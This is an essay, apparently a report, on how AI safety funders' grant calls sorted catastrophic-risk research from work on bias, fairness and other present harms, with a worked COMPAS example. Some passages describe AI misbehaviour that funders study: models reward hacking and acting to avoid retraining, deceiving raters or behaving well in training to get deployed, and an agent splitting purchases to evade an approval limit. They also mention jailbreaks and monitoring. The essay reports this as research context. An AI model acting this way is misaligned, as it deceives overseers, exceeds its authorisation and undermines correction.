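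The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also changed the balance between disciplines, expecting to spend about 70 per cent on computer science and closely related technical fields, up from 50 per cent. The other 30 per cent had to cover economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach. FLI drew its list of suggested topics from the proposals of technical AI safety researchers, so people already in the field had early influence over what the next applicants would study. Reviewers were to look for "a high product of likelihood for success and importance if successful", the same multiplication that favours remote catastrophes in the worked example.

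FLI kept the clause about complementing conventional funding. In answer to an imagined applicant who hoped to repackage a mainstream research programme, it called this "fishing for money" and said it would not fund such proposals, or renew any it had funded by mistake. But requiring AGI relevance also gives applicants a stronger reason to claim it.

*$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018) lists the titles and amounts of the ten grants FLI awarded, which totalled $2 million. Allan Dafoe of Yale received $276,000 for a programme on AI governance, and The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to study how to get competitors in an AI race to keep safety agreements. Together they received 25 per cent of the money. Including James Miller's guide to utility functions for AGI theorists, which might count as economics, would raise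 the share to 29 per cent, almost exactly what FLI had expected.

Judging by their titles, none of the ten projects was about discrimination, privacy, liability or employment. The "fair" in Josh Tenenbaum's "Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation" refers to how agents cooperate rather than to discrimination. FLI co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna told Conn that the new round was "more narrowly focused" than the first, which had covered a diverse set of topics.

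### How neglected was catastrophic risk?

Funders assessed neglect differently even in the same year. In his 2017 talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risks, said that neglectedness "still looks really high", since few other funders had entered the area in the year after Karnofsky's essay. He was referring to transformative AI and its long-term consequences. That December, FLI described AI safety as a whole as a field that had grown considerably. Both descriptions may have been accurate, and FLI also found neglect once it had narrowed the category to AGI.

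Funders and fairness researchers alike can make almost any subject look neglected by describing it narrowly enough. Research on how software screens tenants in one city may have no funders, even though research on discrimination by software may have many. Neglectedness is useful for comparing two problems only if the funder describes both at a similar level of detail. Neither Karnofsky nor FLI gave figures for present harms that would allow such a comparison.

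Existing work is also hard to count. Amodei and colleagues referred to a "large and diverse literature" on issues related to accidents, including robustness and safe exploration. Karnofsky counted only dedicated technical work aimed at potential risks from advanced AI, and found little. Work that makes a company's image recogniser more reliable in bad weather counts as robustness research but falls outside Karnofsky's total, even if the method would also work on a far more powerful system. Excluding it is reasonable if the hardest problems will appear only in such systems. If they are mostly larger versions of today's problems, the field was less neglected than Karnofsky believed.

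Estimates of how neglected a field is go out of date as funders act on them. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that well-funded AI laboratories might end up pursuing every angle that mattered and make his programme superfluous. By 2025 his old organisation, Coefficient Giving, was spending heavily but still considered the area short of money. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, compared with the $6 million or so that FLI had advertised in 2015.

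The comparison with climate change supports the claim that AI safety philanthropy is still small by the standards of some large causes, but it doesn't show that catastrophic AI risk is more neglected than the present harms of AI. Coefficient Giving also called the field underfunded "relative to the scale of the risks", which makes the stakes part of the measure of neglect. If a funder has already included the stakes in its estimate of importance, this counts them twice.

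The same article contains some better evidence of unmet need. Coefficient said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the least promising AI safety grants that Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, was making. Part of the reason was that some groups had needs that more money from the same donor would not meet. Conservative policy organisations might not suit Good Ventures, for instance, and many grantees wanted most of their income to come from other sources. Coefficient admitted that it and Good Ventures supplied a large share of the field's philanthropy and had blind spots, and that it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants.

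### The current defence

Coefficient now argues less that few people are interested and more that markets will not do the work. In *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, Berger and Oehlsen write that companies will do too little to reduce catastrophic risk because everyone shares the benefit and companies cannot charge for most of it. They add that competition pushes companies to cut corners, even when their own staff would like to move more cautiously, and that governments and civil society have been slow to respond. They compare the problem to the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which no company or country had a reason to give up alone.

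Unlike a count of funders, this argument can still hold after philanthropists enter a field, because the market failure can persist. But it also applies to harms that are not catastrophic. A tenant wrongly rejected by a landlord's screening software did not buy the software and cannot switch to another supplier, so the software company has little commercial reason to protect her interests. Elsewhere in the essay, Berger and Oehlsen cite a lack of market power as a reason to help the world's poorest people. Their further point that "the worst case scenarios are so bad" does separate catastrophic risk from the tenant's case, but this is Karnofsky's argument from importance again.

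Markets also provide some safety. Berger and Oehlsen note that self-driving cars have improved largely by becoming safer, and that accidents such as Three Mile Island can turn the public against a whole industry. According to *Who Will Make Money on AI*, a paper on AI markets and US national security, companies' commercial strategies may lead customers to demand either more safety and security or less. Companies probably have the strongest commercial incentive to prevent failures that customers notice and can blame on a supplier. The incentive is weaker for a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm people who never bought the product, so the market-failure argument is most convincing for the risks Coefficient cares about most.

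In 2016 Karnofsky said that the risks he meant did not apply to existing systems. In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that current systems had shown reward hacking, one of the five problems in the 2016 paper, and had behaved strategically to avoid retraining. A researcher can now work on catastrophic risk by studying a system already on the market. The distinction between present and future systems used to roughly match the distinction between smaller and catastrophic harms, but it no longer does. Berger and Oehlsen also list rapid changes that strain institutions among the routes to catastrophe, which includes some of Karnofsky's "other risks" if the changes are fast and dangerous enough.

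In October 2025, a month before it changed its own name, the organisation renamed the programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) attributes the change mainly to a misconception that the funder opposed AI development or technology in general. The organisation also wanted a name that covered work on the benefits of transformative AI, which it thought might include some of the most promising opportunities. It said its core priorities were unchanged, the "vast majority" of its AI grants still aimed to reduce catastrophic risk, and it would choose between grants in the same way. If anything, it expected to broaden the programme over time.

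The new name is broader only in that it includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. It still refers to transformative AI, so harms from ordinary software are no more likely to qualify than before.

The effect of automation on jobs, Karnofsky's main example of a risk he was less likely to fund, has since reappeared in a different grant category. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, lists technical assistance to help emerging economies withstand labour market disruption as an example of a suitable project. According to Arizona State University's notice to its staff, the call offered grants from under $100,000 to over $1 million and was open to individuals, universities, nonprofits and some companies worldwide. Dewey had already connected the subject to the catastrophic-risk programme in 2017. When someone at his talk asked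 about employment, he said that Open Philanthropy would like to fund research on whether job losses, among truck drivers for example, might provoke governments into a dramatic reaction to AI.

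## How does a call for proposals sort research?

Karnofsky's 2016 essay described what Open Philanthropy cared about, but not whether it would fund a particular project. Its two public calls for technical research, in 2021 and 2025, made that much clearer. Both grew out of the worry that people might lose control of very capable AI systems, which Open Philanthropy had to turn into conditions that a computer scientist could meet using the models available at the time.

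### Four directions in 2021

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* uses "alignment" only for AI systems more capable than their designers. A study of an ordinary scheduling assistant would therefore qualify only if it might help with much more capable systems. Anyone inside or outside a university could apply for up to $1 million over at most two years.

Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal wrote the background section, which they said might not represent the whole organisation's views. They thought it plausible that later this century AI would do most productive labour more cheaply than people. They worried that systems more capable than humans might acquire goals nobody intended and seek power to achieve them, until people had lost most or all influence over the future.

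Their account of how this could happen starts with training in which people rate a system's behaviour and the system learns to get high ratings. The raters may be unable to judge very complex work, such as a plan for a national power grid. A system that understands its raters may learn to deceive them. It may also do well throughout training and then pursue an unintended goal in unfamiliar conditions. In the most worrying version, it behaves well during training so that people will deploy it.

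Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in four research directions that addressed these failures: measuring and forecasting risks, enhancing human feedback, interpretability (working out how neural networks arrive at their answers), and truthful and honest AI. It wanted applicants to understand its view of the risk because it thought this would improve their research.

Besides fitting one of the directions, a proposal had to set out, in two to five pages, the project's steps, the outcome the applicants hoped for, and how that outcome would help prevent the failures or otherwise make it less likely that "power-seeking AI systems" would take humanity's influence away. Open Philanthropy wanted most of the proposal to cover the steps and the outcome, but said it would examine the explanation of impact critically.

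Applicants could find much of that explanation in the call itself. Someone who wanted to stop language models from inventing facts could repeat Open Philanthropy's suggestion that truthful systems would help people give better feedback to more advanced ones. The requirement tested whether applicants could follow the funder's reasoning, but was a poor test of whether they agreed with it or would have done the same research anyway.

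### The 2022 awards

Open Philanthropy made the awards in April 2022. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, updated in May 2025, gives the latest total, $16,604,737. Older copies of the page on Open Philanthropy's website give $14,459,002 at first and $15,700,072 after a March 2024 revision. None of the copies divides the money by direction, so the table counts the recipients that Good Ventures names.

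| Direction | What a project should do | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Measure problems such as reward hacking, and how they change as models improve | 2 |
| Enhancing human feedback | Help people judge work that is too difficult or slow for them to check unaided | 7 |
| Interpretability | Explain what is happening inside a neural network | 6 |
| Truthful and honest AI | Build models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe | 8 |
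| Other | (no description) | 1 |

Of the 24 recipients, 15 worked on human feedback or truthfulness. Only two were in the measurement direction, where Open Philanthropy had particularly hoped for work on risks that might appear suddenly and on a global scale. One was Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who had received funding in 2015 to study trading algorithms. The distribution may reflect what academics already wanted to study as much as the funder's priorities.

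If the list is complete, the average award was about $690,000, or $345,000 a year over two years. That is nearly six times the annual average for many of the 2015 projects, and enough to hire people to start a new line of work. Larger grants should therefore have reduced one of the incentives to relabel existing research.

The current list probably makes the awards look more academic than they were. It gives an institution for all 24 recipients. Open Philanthropy's earliest copy of the list also names four people without an institution, and the later copies omit them without explanation.

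### Twenty-one areas in 2025

Open Philanthropy put "technical AI safety" instead of "AI alignment" in the title of its next large technical call. The *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for computing costs, a single project, a new professor's laboratory or a new research organisation.

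Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) attributes part of the increase to the call. Better models had made safety experiments more productive, so by early 2025 the organisation thought a shortage of money and people had replaced a shortage of useful approaches as the main obstacle to progress.

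Open Philanthropy grouped the 21 research areas into five clusters: adversarial tests of AI systems, sophisticated misbehaviour by language models, the inner workings of models, theories that might justify trusting them, and alternative approaches. Several areas concern ways to test, monitor and constrain AI systems that may be untrustworthy. A project had to study large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) or produce insights that might plausibly transfer to them.

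The list was less restrictive than the four directions of 2021. Open Philanthropy expected to fund some research outside the 21 areas, although it would give priority to work within them. It also warned that the list favoured subjects its grant evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research in AI safety.

Open Philanthropy starred the eight areas on the list that it was especially eager to fund. It marked three with a dagger to show that proposals would face a high bar, and advised applicants who had a choice to go elsewhere. The three areas were more transparent designs for AI models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and "moonshots", or entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

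In the accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), Open Philanthropy explains that conceptual work and transparent designs had attracted more intellectual interest than their tractability justified, and that moonshots had failed to make clear progress. It also admits that it might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals in these areas from misguided ones. The daggers cannot mean that it thought the subjects unimportant, because conceptual work and moonshots are much closer to its ultimate worry than most experiments on current chatbots. A philosopher of superintelligence could therefore share all of Open Philanthropy's concerns and still have a harder time getting funded than an engineer who had barely thought about them.

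### Competent violations

One of the starred areas is "jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment". A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model break its developer's rules. In unintentional misalignment, the model breaks them without anyone trying to make it. Eligible proposals in this area had to focus on "competent violations", in which a model effectively pursues a goal it should not. This excluded cases in which models "merely hallucinate" (make up false statements and present them as fact), misunderstand an instruction, make a mistake or get sidetracked from a harmless task.

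Suppose an AI purchasing agent needs approval to spend more than $1,000 on an order. If it misreads an invoice and pays $10,000, it has made a mistake. If it instead splits a $10,000 purchase into eleven orders to stay under the limit, and finds similar tricks when the supplier or the rules change, it is competently pursuing a goal. Only the second case would interest Open Philanthropy, although the company has spent $10,000 without approval in both.

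Open Philanthropy concedes that there is "no bright line" between competent and incompetent violations. It suggests looking for actions that serve some goal at several points in time or in several versions of a situation. This standard is stricter than the one used in most jailbreak research, which usually requires only that a model comply with a request it should refuse or answer one question wrongly.

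Open Philanthropy chose this criterion because it expected incompetent failures to fade as developers made their models generally more capable. Greater capability would not obviously stop a model from pursuing the wrong goal, and could make it better at pursuing it. If the forecast is right, a philanthropist who funds work on incompetent failures is paying for something that companies will do anyway.

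The forecast is plausible for hallucinations, which customers notice and companies want to eliminate, though the guide contains no data to support it. It is much less convincing for discrimination. A hiring model that learns from a firm's past decisions may reject women because the firm did, and a more capable model may only reproduce those decisions more accurately, so further progress won't necessarily fix the problem. A study of this discrimination would still fail the test, because the model doesn't pursue a forbidden goal from one situation to the next. The criterion therefore excludes some failures that Open Philanthropy's reason for it doesn't cover.

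Open Philanthropy also preferred work on "safety" (violations that arise when nobody is trying to cause them) to work on "security" (violations that an adversary provokes). Unintended discrimination in hiring would be a safety problem by that definition. But Open Philanthropy was mostly interested in behaviour that developers had clearly tried to forbid, and less in cases where it was uncertain how the model ought to behave. Fairness researchers often face such uncertainty, because people disagree about what counts as fair treatment.

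The competent-violation criterion was an eligibility rule only for research on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment. For research on models with deliberately planted flaws and on new ways to make models obey rules, competent violations were preferred but not required. This was partly because it may be easier to ensure that a model never gives competent help with a bomb than to ensure that it never makes a mistake.

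### Bias and other present harms

The word "bias" appears several times in the 21 areas, but usually in another sense. One area is the theoretical study of "inductive biases", a training method's tendencies to produce some kinds of solution rather than others. Another concerns the biases of human raters, which a model might exploit to get higher scores.

Open Philanthropy's guide mentions reducing bias in a model's behaviour only once, in the area on applying white-box techniques, which use access to a model's internal workings. There it cites an experiment that tried to reduce bias by adjusting features inside the model, which worked no better than changing the model's instructions. Open Philanthropy cited the experiment as an example of a fair comparison between methods, and did not list bias as a problem it wanted applicants to solve. The guide does not mention toxicity or discrimination.

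Some subjects that matter to people who study present harms do appear, but for other reasons. For example, Open Philanthropy was interested in whether models can infer facts about anonymous writers from their style. This has consequences for privacy, but Open Philanthropy cared about it because a model with this ability might also recognise when people are testing it. In the main call, Open Philanthropy also said that AI might soon automate most knowledge work. It treated this as a reason to keep such systems under human control, and did not discuss the people who would lose their jobs.

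Most of the eligibility rules concerned methods rather than the kind of harm. To study unlearning, which means removing information from a model, an applicant had to test whether an adversary with full access to the model could recover that information. Open Philanthropy had dangerous knowledge such as virology in mind, but a researcher who wanted to remove people's home addresses could meet the same requirement. Likewise, someone who wanted to reduce bias with a white-box technique could meet the formal rule by comparing the technique with the best alternative that didn't need access to the model's internals.

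Meeting a formal rule did not guarantee a grant. Open Philanthropy reserved the right to ask how a proposal connected to its two motivations, which were keeping AI agents of roughly human ability under control and finding safety techniques that would still work on superintelligence. Much of the sorting by type of harm must have happened at that stage, or earlier, when staff chose the 21 areas. A fairness researcher could fit her work under the wording of several areas, but she would have to present it as a test case for something else.

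### Six proposals

The table shows how the same six invented proposals would fare under the different rules of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 and 2018 calls and Open Philanthropy's 2021 and 2025 calls. "Stated" means the call names the subject or gives a rule that clearly settles the verdict. "Inferred" means the verdict depends on interpreting a more general rule, so a reviewer might have disagreed.

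| Proposal | 2015 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit of a hiring model | Eligible (inferred) | Ineligible (inferred) | Ineligible (inferred) | Outside the 21 areas (inferred) |
| Hate-speech classifier for a social network | Eligible (inferred) | Ineligible (inferred) | Ineligible (inferred) | Outside the 21 areas (inferred) |
| Fewer hallucinations in a medical chatbot | Eligible (inferred) | Probably ineligible (inferred) | Fits truthful AI (stated) | Ineligible as jailbreak research (stated); may fit another area (inferred) |
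| Labour-market forecasting | Eligible (stated) | Eligible only if about AGI (inferred) | Ineligible (inferred) | Outside the 21 areas (inferred) |
| Reward hacking as models scale | Eligible (inferred) | Probably eligible (inferred) | Eligible (stated) | Eligible if models exploit human raters' mistakes (stated) |
| Unprompted deception by agents | Eligible (inferred) | Probably eligible (inferred) | Eligible (stated) | Eligible, in a starred area (stated) |

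All six proposals were eligible in 2015, when a project only had to make AI more robust or beneficial. In 2018, projects also had to be relevant to AGI, which probably excluded half of them. Labour-market forecasting remained eligible only in a special form. The 2021 and 2025 calls are more explicit about what is eligible, but they rarely name what they exclude. Neither explicitly rules out bias audits or hate-speech classifiers. These proposals fail because they fit none of the listed subjects, though in 2025 they could in theory still have been funded as exceptions.

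The medical chatbot has the most complicated history. In 2021, a project to stop a model making false statements clearly counted as truthful AI, provided that the applicant could explain how it would help with more powerful systems. By 2025, hallucinations were ineligible in the area on jailbreaks, but Open Philanthropy was especially interested in "activation monitoring", where a researcher trains a small classifier on a model's internal signals to detect when the model is about to state something untrue. A team might therefore have found a suitable area for building such a detector, but probably not for training its chatbot on better medical textbooks.

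A reward-hacking project also had to change to qualify in 2025. A study of how reward hacking grows with model size matched the 2021 measurement direction almost word for word, but in 2025 it had to involve mistakes by the people who rate the model. Open Philanthropy said it was not interested in merely showing that a model could exploit an automated scoring system. This distinction does not depend on whether the harms are present or future. Calls also sort research within the narrower usage of AI safety, and they turn away some people who share the funder's concerns.

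Open Philanthropy's call favoured research on deception by agents most. It suggested further study of situations in which models seem to deceive their supervisors without being told to, including work on whether the models are only playing a role. An applicant could therefore reach a sceptical conclusion and still fit the call.

Small changes might have made some of the excluded proposals eligible. An audit that only measured how often a hiring model rejected women would not have obviously fit any of Open Philanthropy's research areas in 2025. But Open Philanthropy also wanted studies of the motives, habits and values that guide a language model's choices across many situations, which it called "black-box LLM psychology". A researcher could have run many of the same experiments with the same fictional job applicants and asked what made the model choose between them. The resulting paper would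 have had a different audience, and might have been less useful to an employer who wanted to know whether the software was lawful.

The hate-speech researcher could have adapted the project by studying a model's output instead of people's posts. The activation monitoring category covered several kinds of bad behaviour by models, and Open Philanthropy did not treat its list of them as exhaustive. The labour forecast would have been harder to adapt because it was not technical research on AI systems. It fitted more naturally under a different call.

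### Six subjects in the governance call

The governance call worked almost the other way round. In the technical call, Open Philanthropy gave detailed rules about methods and kinds of failure. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, the organisation was flexible about the subject but strict about the scale of harm. The six subject areas were:

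- technical AI governance, such as ways to test models or secure them against theft
- the development of government policy
- policies for the companies that build the most advanced AI
- international governance
- law, including liability and antitrust
- strategic analysis, including forecasts of when and how dangerous AI might arrive

Coefficient Giving would consider exceptional proposals outside its six subjects if they were relevant to catastrophic risks from AI. It excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", and wanted proposals about effects on the scale of transformative AI. A lawyer studying liability for biased hiring software would therefore be ineligible, even though her work fell under one of the six subjects. She could qualify, using much of the same legal expertise, if she studied who should pay when an AI company's model helps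 somebody start a pandemic.

A labour economist might have qualified under strategic analysis by forecasting an upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution, especially if she linked it to a catastrophe. A forecast of call-centre job losses in Ohio by 2030 would probably have been too small in scale. If she studied poorer countries, she could have applied to the separate global health call, which, according to Arizona State University, accepted applications until 21 August 2026.

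The clause on catastrophic risk affected more than Coefficient's own budget. With an applicant's permission, Coefficient could share proposals with more than 20 other philanthropists who had said they were concerned about the same risks. Applicants did not have to agree with its staff, and Coefficient expected many strong applicants to hold significantly different views. But it looked first at the applicant's record, the applicant's judgement, and whether the proposal had a plausible strategy for reducing catastrophic risk.

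### How other funders described their scope

The FTX Future Fund, like the Long-Term Future Fund, defined its scope mainly by time horizon. It was a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI as one of several interests, and ended that year when the exchange collapsed. A concern with the long term does not by itself exclude any type of AI harm, but an applicant proposing a bias audit would have had to explain why the audit would still matter many generations later.

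The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives a more varied description of what it wants to fund. Its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, gives first priority to the risk that AI will cause human extinction, as one of the fund's 2026 assessors explains in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026). Tallinn's suggestions for restricting AI include speed limits on training and a global off switch, but also liability laws and labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a machine. Campaigners against present harms have their own reasons to want liability and labelling, so a project on either could appeal to both them and Tallinn even if they don't agree about extinction.

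SFF's separate tracks extend further beyond extinction risk. The Freedom Track is for work that prevents concentrations of authority and protects free speech, privacy and private property. The Fairness Track favours work that counters monopolies and abuses of power and gives the world's majority a larger role in AI governance. Each of these tracks had three assessors in 2026, compared with six for the main track, according to Shapira.

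Under these descriptions, a study of workplace surveillance could be eligible for its own sake, as a matter of privacy or abuse of power. The hiring audit is less clearly eligible, because the Fairness Track is about power and not specifically about unequal error rates or rejections. Assessors might even mark down the hate-speech classifier under the Freedom Track if they saw it as a tool for censorship.

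### The calls of 2026

In 2026 Coefficient put more of its effort into finding and creating organisations itself. It had already shifted staff time from the governance call to looking for critical gaps. In 2025 it committed a combined $351 million to technical safety, security and training new researchers, and it was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

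One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is four times what Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on the entire 2025 technical call. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient also approved $10 million for him to set up an institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster decisions may greatly help grantees, but outsiders have less opportunity to examine the criteria when a grant begins with a conversation rather than a public call.

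Coefficient Giving issued a new public call in September 2026, for founders of AI safety organisations. *About Project Tailwind* compares what Coefficient wants to the institutions that make other industries safer, such as aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Those institutions spend most of their time on failures far too small to set back civilisation, but Project Tailwind has a higher threshold. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient automatically filters out any submission "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI", along with those that its systems identify as AI-generated.

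Founders may propose ideas that are not on Coefficient's list, and can ask for anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million. But a proposal to audit hiring software for bias may never reach a human reader. In 2025, a similar applicant could at least have hoped that someone at Open Philanthropy would make an exception.

Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, invited technical proposals in 2026 on how to understand, predict and control risks from the most advanced AI systems. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* lists two funding tiers, one of up to $1 million and another of $1 million to more than $5 million. Its title uses "trustworthy" where Open Philanthropy had used "safety".

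Coefficient Giving may publish further technical calls, and early-career researchers may help write them. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, by the AI safety training programme MATS, describes a placement with the funder's technical team. Under a mentor's guidance, fellows may draft a section of a future call, which usually involves a long literature review and consulting many outside people. Coefficient has funded MATS since 2019, when it gave $250,000 to what was then a side project by some students. A fellow in a programme that Coefficient funds could therefore help decide which research other newcomers can apply to do.

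## What fell outside, and who paid for it?

The bias audit and the hate-speech classifier that fitted none of Open Philanthropy's research areas belong to established fields with their own methods, and other funders have paid for much of that work. Those funders also wrote grant categories, and a researcher worried about human extinction would have found some of them as hard to fit as the bias auditor found Open Philanthropy's.

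### Counting false positives

One of the best-known bias audits concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Defendants answer a questionnaire, and the program scores them from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. It counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

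A false positive is someone COMPAS rated as higher-risk but the police did not arrest again. The false-positive rate is the share of false positives among everyone the police did not arrest again.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People with no new arrest | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, people rated higher-risk | 805 | 349 |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of rearrested people rated low-risk | 28% | 48% |
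| Share of people rated higher-risk who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a higher-risk COMPAS score. They were three times as likely when the journalists raised the cutoff and counted only scores of 8 or more. Among defendants who did reoffend, COMPAS gave low scores to white people more often than to Black people.

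The makers of COMPAS replied that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of reoffending, whoever received it. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness, quotes this claim. The last row of the table largely supports it.

Both sides could be right because the police had rearrested 51 per cent of the Black defendants in the data and 39 per cent of the white ones. To see why this matters, suppose a program assesses 1,000 northerners, of whom 500 will reoffend, and 1,000 southerners, of whom 400 will. In both regions it flags 60 per cent of the future reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 500 northerners, 200 of them wrongly, and 400 southerners, 160 of them wrongly. The false-positive rate is 40 per cent for northerners (200 of the 500 who will not reoffend)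 and 27 per cent for southerners (160 of 600).

Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a program for predicting reoffending cannot meet several common standards of fairness at once if it makes any mistakes and the groups it scores reoffend at different rates. Somebody has to choose which standard to give up, and a sensible choice depends on what happens to the people the program flags. A false positive does far more damage if a high score leads to jail than if it leads to a place on a training course.

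*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how the journalists assembled their data set. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent and distorted the last row of the table, but it hardly affected the false-positive rates. The difference between arrests and crimes is harder to correct for. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the white defendants who appear law-abiding in the data just weren't caught, and arrest records alone can't reveal this.

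### A separate research community

In February 2018, more than 450 people from computer science, law, sociology and other disciplines were due to meet at New York University's law school for the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*, 2018). The organisers had built the conference on a series of smaller workshops, so the field was taking shape at about the time of the Future of Life Institute's first competition. They accepted 17 papers. One of the two best-paper awards went to Chouldechova and three colleagues, who had studied software that helps child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen calls to a maltreatment hotline.

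The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, now runs the conference under the name FAccT, which the bibliography dblp first records for 2021. In 2026, its ninth year, FAccT received 985 papers and accepted 325. The largest group, 115 papers, was mainly about evaluating AI systems. Another 40 dealt with power and practice, and 30 with law and policy. The programme chairs described the community's subject as "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing", so fairness researchers use "safe" for their own work too, although they have not named their field after it.

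### Content moderation and its own "safety"

Content moderation usually starts with a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule. Engineers train it on posts that people have labelled. The company chooses two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the higher one and sends those between the two to a human reviewer.

The human reviewer is necessary because most posts are harmless. Suppose users write a million posts a day and 1,000 of them contain threats. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other posts will flag 900 threats and 9,990 harmless posts, so more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. If the company deletes everything the classifier flags, it will silence thousands of people a day who did nothing wrong. If it raises the threshold, it will miss more threats.

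Reviewers need enough time and enough knowledge of the people involved to tell a threat from a song lyric or a joke between friends, and often they have neither. Companies train the next classifier on the reviewers' decisions, so it may learn their mistakes. Researchers therefore measure how often reviewers agree with each other and how well classifiers handle slang and languages with little training data. If a classifier mistakes one group's slang for abuse, that group will have a higher false-positive rate, as Black defendants did with COMPAS.

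Internet companies were calling this work "trust and safety" long before they released chatbots, and AI developers adopted the word "safety" from them. Google, for example, has used the name "safety settings" for the controls that let customers block hate speech or sexual content from its Gemini models. A safety team at an AI company may work on both racist jokes and instructions for making nerve gas. It can often use the same methods, since a classifier can check a model's answers for either. The companies therefore use "safety" more broadly than the existential-risk funders do.

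Content moderation is a poor cause for a philanthropist by Karnofsky's test of neglectedness, because platforms already pay for it to keep their users and advertisers. This argument is weaker for countries where a platform earns little and has few reviewers who speak the language.

Researchers who study labour conditions, surveillance and disinformation rely more on interviews, contracts, court records and social-network data. Labour researchers look at the pay and health of people who label training data or review violent videos, and at warehouse jobs where software sets the pace. Surveillance researchers study who can watch whom, such as employers who record every keystroke or police who search a database of faces. Disinformation researchers trace how false stories spread and test whether corrections change anyone's mind. The remedy in these fields may be a law, a union agreement or a decision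 not to use the system, so these projects fit poorly into a call for technical research, whatever kind of harm the funder wants to prevent.

### Four funding programmes

The first large philanthropic fund for this kind of work followed Musk's donation by two years. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network (eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation), LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and others announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. According to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017), they contributed $27 million to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI. The first grants, announced by the MIT Media Lab, gave nine organisations $7.6 million and focused on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles. The associated Ethics and Governance of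 AI Initiative helped pay for the 2018 fairness conference, along with the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook's research arm.

The second programme was the Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started with Amazon in 2019. Each partner committed up to $10 million over three years, according to the engineering society ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. The NSF later ran a safety programme with money from Open Philanthropy.

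In its first call, NSF (2019) invited research on detecting bias, explaining decisions and making systems accountable. It also suggested proving that certain fairness criteria contradict each other, as Chouldechova had done two years earlier. But projects had to "clearly be driven by fairness considerations" and show computational innovation, and the lead researcher needed expertise in computer science, so a sociologist who wanted to interview rejected job applicants could join a team but not lead one. NSF advised applicants whose main subject was differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics without exposing individuals, to apply to a different programme with a separate budget, although privacy and fairness both concern present harms.

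Amazon sells AI systems, so it had a stake in what counted as fair. NSF said the company would not help select proposals, but this did little to reassure sceptics, who worried that Amazon, Facebook and Google had too much influence over AI standards (AIwire, 2019). Their concern was reasonable, because a sponsor can affect a field through the subject of a call without seeing any applications. NSF wrote in this call that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", a purpose that suits a company that sells them better than a researcher who suspects that some should never have gone into use.

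NSF made 21 awards in the first two rounds and 13 more in 2022, and has since archived the programme.

In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they were contributing a much larger sum, more than $200 million, to help AI serve the public interest. They adopted five priorities from the US vice president, Kamala Harris, which the Ford Foundation summarised as democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, the transparency and accountability of AI companies, and international rules. Under these headings, the foundations supported work against disinformation and for labour rights, and efforts to hold companies responsible for racial, social and economic bias.

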